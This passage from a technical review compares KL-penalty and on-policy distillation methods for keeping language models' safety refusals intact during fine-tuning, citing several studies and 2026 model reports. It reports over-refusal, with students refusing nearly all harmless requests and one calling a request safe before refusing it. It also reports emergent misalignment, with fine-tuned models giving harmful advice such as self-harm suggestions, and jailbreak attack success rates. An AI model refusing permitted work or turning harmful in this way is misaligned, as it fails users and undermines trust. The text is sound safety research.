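The teacher's instruction mattered far more than the direction of the KL. Fu and colleagues generated 30 refusal instructions and measured each one's *teacher flip rate*, which is how often it turned a harmful reply from the frozen model into a safe one. They then trained students with three of the instructions. On Qwen3-0.6B, the flip rates were 11%, 71% and 78%, and the students' average composite scores were 64.2, 81.9 and 84.4. The scores varied by 20 points across the three instructions, compared with 0.62 across the three divergences. The target also mattered more than the form of the penalty in PACT, where changing the reference's predictions brought the largest gain.

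The instructions with higher flip rates also led to more refusals of harmless requests. The students trained with the weakest instruction refused 0.3% of the WildBenign requests on average, and those trained with the strongest refused 23.5%. Refusals of these requests also rose on the other two models in this test. Fu and colleagues nevertheless write that over-refusal did not increase correspondingly. The refusal rates behind the 23.5% average varied widely across the data mixtures, with a standard deviation of 18 points.

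The main comparison is between OPSA and ThinkSafe, an off-policy method. In ThinkSafe, the model is instructed to refuse and writes refusals, Llama Guard filters out the unsafe ones, and the model then trains on the remaining text with ordinary cross-entropy. Both methods used prompts from the SafeChain dataset. The table gives average harmfulness and over-refusal for the five models.

| Model | Harmfulness, ThinkSafe | Harmfulness, OPSA | Over-refusal, ThinkSafe | Over-refusal, OPSA |
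|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% | 15.4% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% | 32.3% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

OPSA lowered both rates on three of the models. On Qwen3-1.7B, it cut harmfulness by ten points, but the model refused more than twice as many harmless requests. That model refused 2.9% of the harmless requests in XSTest and 20.8% of those in WildBenign, so the measured refusal rate depends on which requests are used. Averaged over the five models, OPSA also scored 3.0 points higher on mathematics, science and programming.

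These gains cannot be credited to on-policy training alone, because Fu and colleagues do not test OPSA's changes one at a time. OPSA trains on the student's own replies, replaces cross-entropy with a KL over the next-token distributions, and does not filter the replies. Its teacher is also told to answer harmless prompts, whereas ThinkSafe's model generates its harmless replies without such an instruction. That instruction alone could explain much of the lower over-refusal.

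They also tested whether reworded prompts or supplied openings could get around the refusals. Attacks succeeded less often on average against OPSA than against ThinkSafe in 13 of 20 combinations of model and attack. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models when the attacker kept revising its prompt in response to the model's replies.

### Token-level and sequence-level penalties on the same requests

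Strauss and colleagues took 6,000 requests from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half harmless. In each half, some requests were plainly worded and others imitated a jailbreak. Each request was followed by an instruction to refuse if the model considered it unsafe. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B student with a Qwen3-8B teacher for four passes through the data, using three random seeds. A GPT-5.6 model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

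The teacher refused 17.5% of the harmless requests. The student trained with a sequence-level reverse KL ended up refusing nearly all requests, both harmless and harmful. With a token-level penalty, the student moved towards the teacher's refusal rates during training, refusing fewer harmless requests and more harmful ones. Results on separate test requests were similar.

Besides refusals of harmful requests, Strauss and colleagues report the share of all requests that the student handles correctly, by refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. Half the requests are harmful, so a student that refuses everything scores 50%. Token-level training raised the student's score substantially, while sequence-level training lowered it. A researcher who counted only refusals of harmful requests might have picked the sequence-level student as the safest.

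This is better evidence about token- versus sequence-level penalties than MiniLLM's results, because one of the token-level students, like the sequence-level student, used reverse KL on its own replies. The sequence-level updates were noisier because that method estimated its gradient from the sampled tokens, while the token-level method summed over the whole vocabulary. But noise alone would be unlikely to make the student refuse almost every prompt across three seeds, a shift that the future agreement bias predicts.

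The token-level experiments included forward KL, reverse KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Strauss and colleagues plot the three separately but do not distinguish their effects on refusals. This is compatible with their gradient theory, because the student already refused some requests of each kind.

Strauss and colleagues repeated the experiment with reasoning enabled for both models. The teacher now refused only 7.5% of the harmless requests. Over-refusal under the sequence-level penalty appeared slightly later in training, but the student still came to refuse nearly all the harmless requests. In one example, a user asked how to get rid of computer viruses. The student wrote in its reasoning that the request was safe, then refused it. The varied text in the reasoning did not prevent the bias, because the student still had to choose between a short refusal and a long answer afterward.

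The result was the same with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher refused 12% of the harmless requests, and the sequence-level student again refused nearly all of them. The researchers had to change the instruction for this pair because, with the original wording, the student refused 10% and the teacher 32%, so even a perfect match would have raised the student's refusal rate. With the new wording, the student started at 19.5%, above the teacher.

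The size of the effect probably depends on details that may not apply when a penalty anchors a student to its reference. The instruction called for a short, standard refusal, which made the contrast with a long answer especially large. The penalty also summed the disagreement over the reply instead of averaging it. Most importantly, the student and teacher were different models from the start, unlike an anchored student and its reference. The experiment shows that a sequence-level penalty can lead a student to refuse harmless requests even when its teacher answers most of them, but it doesn't show how far an anchored student would have to drift before this happened.

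### A forward KL on dangerous requests

SafeGrad is closer to anchoring in the strict sense, because its target is the frozen, aligned model without any extra instruction. Yi and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data and keeps a small set of dangerous requests with safe answers. At each step, the trainer computes one gradient from the customer's data and another from a forward KL to the frozen model on the safety set. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, the trainer replaces the task gradient with

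g_task − (g_task · g_safety / ‖g_safety‖²) × g_safety

This removes the part of the task gradient that opposes the safety gradient. If the safety gradient is (1, 0) and the task gradient is (−0.5, 1), the new task gradient is (0, 1). The trainer then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ. To a first approximation, the task update no longer raises the safety loss on that batch, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum a strong enough task gradient can outweigh the anchor.

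The main experiments fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT on 1,000 examples, mostly of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, with 5 to 25% harmful examples mixed in. The safety set had 100 examples. The results with 20% harmful data separate the contribution of the gradient step from that of the KL:

| Method | Harmful replies | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.1% | 94.4% |
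| Safe answers mixed into the data | 32.7% | 93.8% |
| Gradient correction with an ordinary refusal loss | 11.7% | 93.7% |
| Gradient correction with forward KL | 4.4% | 93.5% |

KL's advantage over the ordinary refusal loss, which is cross-entropy on the written safe answers, was larger when safety examples were scarce. With 10% harmful data and ten safety examples, the rate of harmful replies was 4.6% with KL and 31.5% with the refusal loss. With KL, the rate stayed between 3.5% and 4.6% across 10 to 200 examples. Yi and colleagues say that the refusal loss was comparable only with at least 100 examples.

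Both losses are forward KLs with different targets, so this comparison does not show which direction works better. Cross-entropy trains the student to reproduce one written answer, which may differ from how the aligned model would have refused. The KL term supplies the aligned model's probability for every token, including likely and unlikely alternatives. Yi and colleagues attribute the better results to this additional information. For a trainer with access to the aligned model, the experiment is a good reason to use its probabilities instead of a few hand-written refusals. The KL term uses roughly twice the memory-time of the refusal loss, mainly because the frozen model has to process the safety examples as well.

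SafeGrad does not measure over-refusal, and its safety set consists of dangerous requests, so the KL term does not directly keep the student close to the reference on harmless requests. Some of the reduction in harmful replies could therefore come with extra refusals of harmless requests. The runs also included data that taught the model to comply. On entirely harmless data, Yi and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.02 between the gradients, which means they did not conflict on average. The similarity fell to −0.05 with 25% harmful data and −0.16 when all the data was harmful. The gradient correction would probably do less for a medical assistant trained on ordinary questions, although the KL term could still preserve its refusals.

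Yi and colleagues could also make the anchor very strong with little loss on the task. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 100 reduced harmful replies from 4.4% to as low as 3.4%, and task accuracy only from 93.9% to 92.8%. The anchor acted on dangerous requests, while the task was to classify reviews, so the two terms rarely favored different outputs for the same prompt.

### A KL penalty on the training data itself

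Kaczér and colleagues applied the penalty to the fine-tuning data, where it competes directly with the new task. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly elsewhere. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm to someone who asks an everyday question. They mainly measured the share of misaligned answers to general questions, not the share of refusals, so their results are indirect evidence about keeping refusals.

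Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was fine-tuned on four sets of subtly harmful answers. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.1, but the paper does not specify its direction. Another method kept the ordinary loss and added 5% more data, made up of harmless prompts with answers from the original model. If those answers were sampled from the reference model, training on them acts as a forward KL penalty to the reference, estimated from the sampled text on a different set of prompts. The table shows misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the training domain.

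| Training data | General: no defence | General: KL penalty | General: original model's answers added | In domain: no defence | In domain: KL penalty | In domain: original model's answers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 54.1% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 22.7% | 8.7% | 22.5% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 4.9% | 51.7% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
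| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 17.7% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment in every case, even though the trainer computed it only on the narrow training data. A penalty on medical questions can therefore protect behaviour on other prompts through the shared parameters. But it also kept the model from fully learning the narrow task. Although the task here was harmful, Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a provider may want a defence that does not interfere with the customer's task. Training also on the original model's answers to other prompts did not impair learning of the narrow task.

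The KL-trained models also gave far fewer incoherent answers to general questions, at most 2.3%, compared with 12 to 17% for the models trained with the added answers. This study does not count incoherent answers as misaligned, so the misalignment rates alone make adding answers look somewhat better than it is. Kaczér and colleagues ran each setting once. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, the KL penalty again reduced general misalignment, from 35.4% to 2.5% after training on medical advice.

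Kaczér and colleagues recommend selecting the added examples instead of drawing them at random. Their method favours answers to which the aligned model assigns a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models do. Many of the highest-ranking examples were refusals, which the researchers removed because they led to more incoherent answers to general questions. A trainer therefore could not assume that the resulting data would preserve refusals.

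A KL penalty on the training data can stop a model from learning a harmless task. In one test, the model was trained on algebra problems with the meanings of the arithmetic symbols swapped. After ordinary fine-tuning, it solved 30 to 38% of the problems, depending on how the symbols were swapped. With the penalty, it solved 0 to 1%, no more than before training. The penalty did no harm in another test, where the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. It answered 44.6% correctly with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

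The complete failure on algebra is surprising for such a small weight. If the penalty were forward KL and the trainer averaged both terms over the same tokens, a student that could represent any distribution would put at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of its probability on a token that the new data always gives. The penalty's scaling, its direction or the path of training could explain the failure, but the experiment does not show which. A weight that works in one implementation may therefore be far too strong in another.

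In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, Kaczér and colleagues varied the penalty weight with three seeds. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty. It reached 88% with a weight of 0.1 and 78% with 0.3, and fell to 61% with a weight of 1. These runs did not measure safety, so they show only that a stronger penalty lowers accuracy.

Kaczér and colleagues also cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment only while it remains in the loss. After the penalty was removed, a short period of training was enough for the misalignment to spread. If refusals behave the same way, a company that trains a model with a KL penalty and then passes it to a customer for more fine-tuning would need the penalty in that training as well.

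## What published training recipes use

A trainer who did not keep a KL penalty throughout training can still try to restore lost behaviour afterwards, using an earlier version of the model as the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes one such experiment, which used token-level reverse KL. Several large developers now use similar losses to merge specialist models into one. Most of their reports describe a single finished recipe, so they are better evidence of what developers choose than of whether the choice was right.

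### Restoring instruction-following after training on company documents

The AI company Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents. Its researchers started from Qwen3-8B, an open chat model that already followed instructions well. They tracked how many questions about the documents the model answered correctly and its score on IF-eval, a common instruction-following benchmark.

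Training on documents alone taught the model a good deal about the company but nearly halved its IF-eval score. To limit the damage, the researchers mixed in chat data, pairing prompts from the Tulu 3 dataset with replies sampled from the original Qwen3-8B. They describe this data as a forward KL regulariser. Mixtures with at least 30% chat data preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions, but no mixture preserved all of it. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

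The researchers then ran on-policy distillation on the model trained with 70% documents and 30% chat. This model wrote replies to Tulu 3 prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B supplied the probability of each sampled token. Training lowered the reverse KL at each token without accounting for that token's effect on later ones. This stage used no company documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IF-eval |
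|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70% model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points lost on IF-eval. The score on company questions also rose five points, which the researchers attribute to some transfer from better chat skills.

This was a mild loss, however, because a model that scores 79% still follows most instructions. Its own replies therefore contain plenty of the behaviour that the teacher favours, unlike those of a model that has almost stopped refusing. Recovery with reverse KL would have been harder from the 45% model, but the published results do not include a recovery from that model. Thinking Machines notes that supervised fine-tuning can add new tokens to what a model might say, while reverse KL works within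 what it already says. The experiment did not measure refusals or test forward KL in the recovery stage.

Distilling from an earlier version can also undo the new training. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics and distilled it towards its checkpoint from before that training. Its mathematics scores fell back almost exactly to their old level. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family caused nearly the same decline, even though it scored slightly higher than the student at the start.

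The company knowledge probably survived because the recovery stage used only chat prompts. This suggests restoring the medical assistant's refusals with a recovery stage that includes dangerous requests but not ordinary medical questions.

### Training a model on its own samples

To test whether ordinary fine-tuning on a model's own replies is harmless, Thinking Machines also sampled replies to the Tulu 3 prompts from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them. Every practical learning rate lowered its IF-eval score. Chen and colleagues had also found forgetting after fine-tuning on answers from the starting model.

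Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation for the result of this test. The average gradient starts at zero because the training data comes from the model itself. But each batch contains slightly too many of some tokens and too few of others, so training on it changes the model a little. The fixed data then no longer matches the current model, and small errors accumulate until the training is effectively off-policy.

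If that explanation is right, the problem comes from treating sampled tokens as targets and has little to do with the direction of the KL. Full-vocabulary forward KL and sampled-token reverse KL both have zero gradient at every prefix where the student and reference agree. For reverse KL, this is because the log-ratio is zero for any token the student samples. The finding is therefore a reason to compute an anchor from the reference's probabilities instead of training on its sampled replies, but not a reason to prefer either KL direction.

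### Merging specialists into one model

In *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, a developer trains several specialist models in fields such as programming and mathematics. A single student then replies to prompts from all the fields, and the specialist for each prompt supplies the target probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports replacing an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with this method. The specialists mostly have skills that the student lacks, so the method teaches the student more than it anchors it, although an aligned model could be the teacher for dangerous requests.

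*DeepSeek-V4*, *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describe a reverse KL over the full vocabulary. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) describe methods that need only the teacher's probability for the token the student sampled. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method for a small document-reading model that compares several candidate tokens at each position.

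*Kimi K3* (2026) presents an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3's developers reward each sampled token by the log-ratio between teacher and student, and clip this reward for stability. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* (genaiassembling) reports that they use nine teachers.

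Two recipes do not use reverse KL. *Micius-Flash* (2026) uses forward KL on the student's replies, and *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. All the recipes below apply their penalty at the token level.

| Recipe | Divergence | Tokens compared | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Reverse KL | Full vocabulary | More than ten, including mathematics and coding |
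| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | Reverse KL | Full vocabulary | Twelve specialists |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Reverse KL | Full vocabulary | One for agentic tasks, one for alignment, including safety |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Reverse KL | Sampled token | Several, including safety alignment |
| *Motif 3* | Log-ratio loss | Sampled token | Seven specialists |
| *Kimi K3* | Reverse KL, clipped | Sampled token | General, agentic and coding, each at three levels of reasoning effort |
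| *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* | Reverse KL, capped | Top K | Five document-reading specialists |
| *Micius-Flash* | Forward KL | Teacher's top 32 and a tail bucket | Four specialists |
| *Pistis Technical Report* | Jensen–Shannon | Next-token distributions | A larger model of the same family |

These developers use different data, teachers and starting models, so a better result from one recipe does not show that its divergence caused the improvement. Developers may also never publish the versions they tried and dropped.

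*Micius-Flash* picks its tokens from the teacher's distribution, so the opening tokens of a firm refusal would keep the full forward KL gradient. Judging by the gradient formulas alone, its loss is the one in the table best suited to restoring a refusal that has nearly vanished.

*Pistis Technical Report* alternates five steps of distillation with five of reinforcement learning when training its 9-billion-parameter models. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence with equal weight on student and teacher, but Strauss and colleagues showed that this divergence shares reverse KL's weakness on tokens the student rarely produces.

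Clipping could weaken recovery further. In the earlier example, the student draws the refusal opener once in 10,000 attempts. That draw has a log-ratio of 9.1, so a limit of 5 would remove almost half of its effect. Clipping also affects a small number of influential tokens in ordinary training. In the mathematics runs by Shao and colleagues, which did not clip, the 5% of tokens with the largest gaps between teacher and student accounted for 54.1% of the total gradient size.

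*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* caps the divergence at each position. If a trainer implemented such a cap by simply clamping the loss at a maximum value, positions above the cap would contribute no gradient. The reverse KL at the position where the refusal was lost is about 2.3 nats, so a cap of 2 would remove the penalty's gradient there.

### Safety teachers and safety scores

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* gives scores for 12 benchmarks before and after distillation, alongside the best teacher's score on each. The student beat the best teacher on eight and fell short on four. None of the benchmarks measures safety, so the scores don't show the effect of the model's safety teacher. Even a refusal score would not isolate that effect, because the developers also combine the distillation signal with an ordinary reinforcement learning reward by default.

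The same results include an approximate test of anchoring. On five benchmarks, the best teacher was the student itself before distillation. After distillation, its scores on those benchmarks changed by between −3.9 and +4.1 points, with the largest fall in creative writing, from 90.1 to 86.2. The merged model lost some of the student's earlier ability even though the earlier version was available as a teacher. The other teachers may have caused the fall through the shared parameters, but the published comparison does not separate their effects.

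How a developer averages the loss also determines how much weight a safety teacher gets. The recipe in *Beam Model Technical Report* averages over all trainable tokens in a batch. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), on merging specialists that handle both images and text, does the same and notes that this weights each field by its share of the response tokens.

If a tenth of the replies are 30-token refusals and the rest are 3,000-token agent transcripts, averaging over all tokens gives the refusals about 0.1% of the weight. MiMo's formula averages within each reply first, which would give them 10%. A developer who notices the difference can make up for it by adding safety prompts.

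*Motif 3* omits the usual KL term towards a reference policy during distillation. No term then directly penalises the model for losing old behaviour that no specialist covers, so whether the model keeps that behaviour depends on how the specialists' training changes the shared parameters.

### Why token-level reverse KL became common

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls reverse KL the de facto loss for on-policy distillation. It became so partly because the method as a whole succeeded. Thinking Machines reprints results from Alibaba's Qwen3 report in which on-policy distillation raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. These results explain why developers copied the method, but they do not compare forward and reverse KL.

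Thinking Machines says it chose per-token reverse KL "for simplicity". RLHF code already computes a reverse KL to a reference model, so replacing that reference with the teacher can take a one-line change. Thinking Machines also ignored each token's effect on later tokens for simplicity. It calls the calculation that includes this effect more mathematically correct, but found that it did not improve results.

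Compute is another stated reason, though it mainly concerns how many vocabulary tokens to compare at each position. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes the full-vocabulary calculation as computationally demanding and the sampled-token version as the most widely adopted. For a 10,000-token reply and a 150,000-token vocabulary, the full version needs 1.5 billion teacher probabilities, while the sampled version needs 10,000.

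This may have favoured reverse KL indirectly, because the student's own reply already supplies the samples for a reverse KL estimate, while forward KL needs more from the teacher at each prefix. This explanation is an inference from the formulas, and the developers do not give it as a reason.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that estimating KL from single sampled tokens gives noisy gradients and often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek used the full token distributions instead. It made this practical by storing the outputs of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputing the probabilities when needed. With both full distributions available, forward KL takes about as much computation as reverse KL, so neither computation nor variance explains why DeepSeek kept the reverse direction.

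*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* justifies its choice of KL direction by arguing that mode-seeking concentrates the student on the teacher's high-confidence continuations, which is "exactly what capability transfer wants". This aim is reasonable when a student is learning to program, but not for a KL penalty that has to preserve occasional refusals.

*OvisOCR3 Technical Report* reports that comparing several candidate tokens worked better overall than using the sampled token alone, especially for parsing documents. Other results suggest that simpler signals are enough for teaching skills. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, a reward of +1 when the teacher gives a token more probability than the student does, and −1 when it gives less, did at least as well as reverse KL. In on-policy distillation, Li and colleagues restricted the penalty to tokens that were among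 the most probable for both student and teacher without losing performance.

Neither simplification would work well when a refusal has nearly vanished. In the earlier example, the ±1 signal gives the refusal opener an average push of about 0.0002, less than a fifth of reverse KL's weak 0.0011. Restricting the penalty to shared tokens could remove the push altogether, just as restricting it to the student's top k tokens could.
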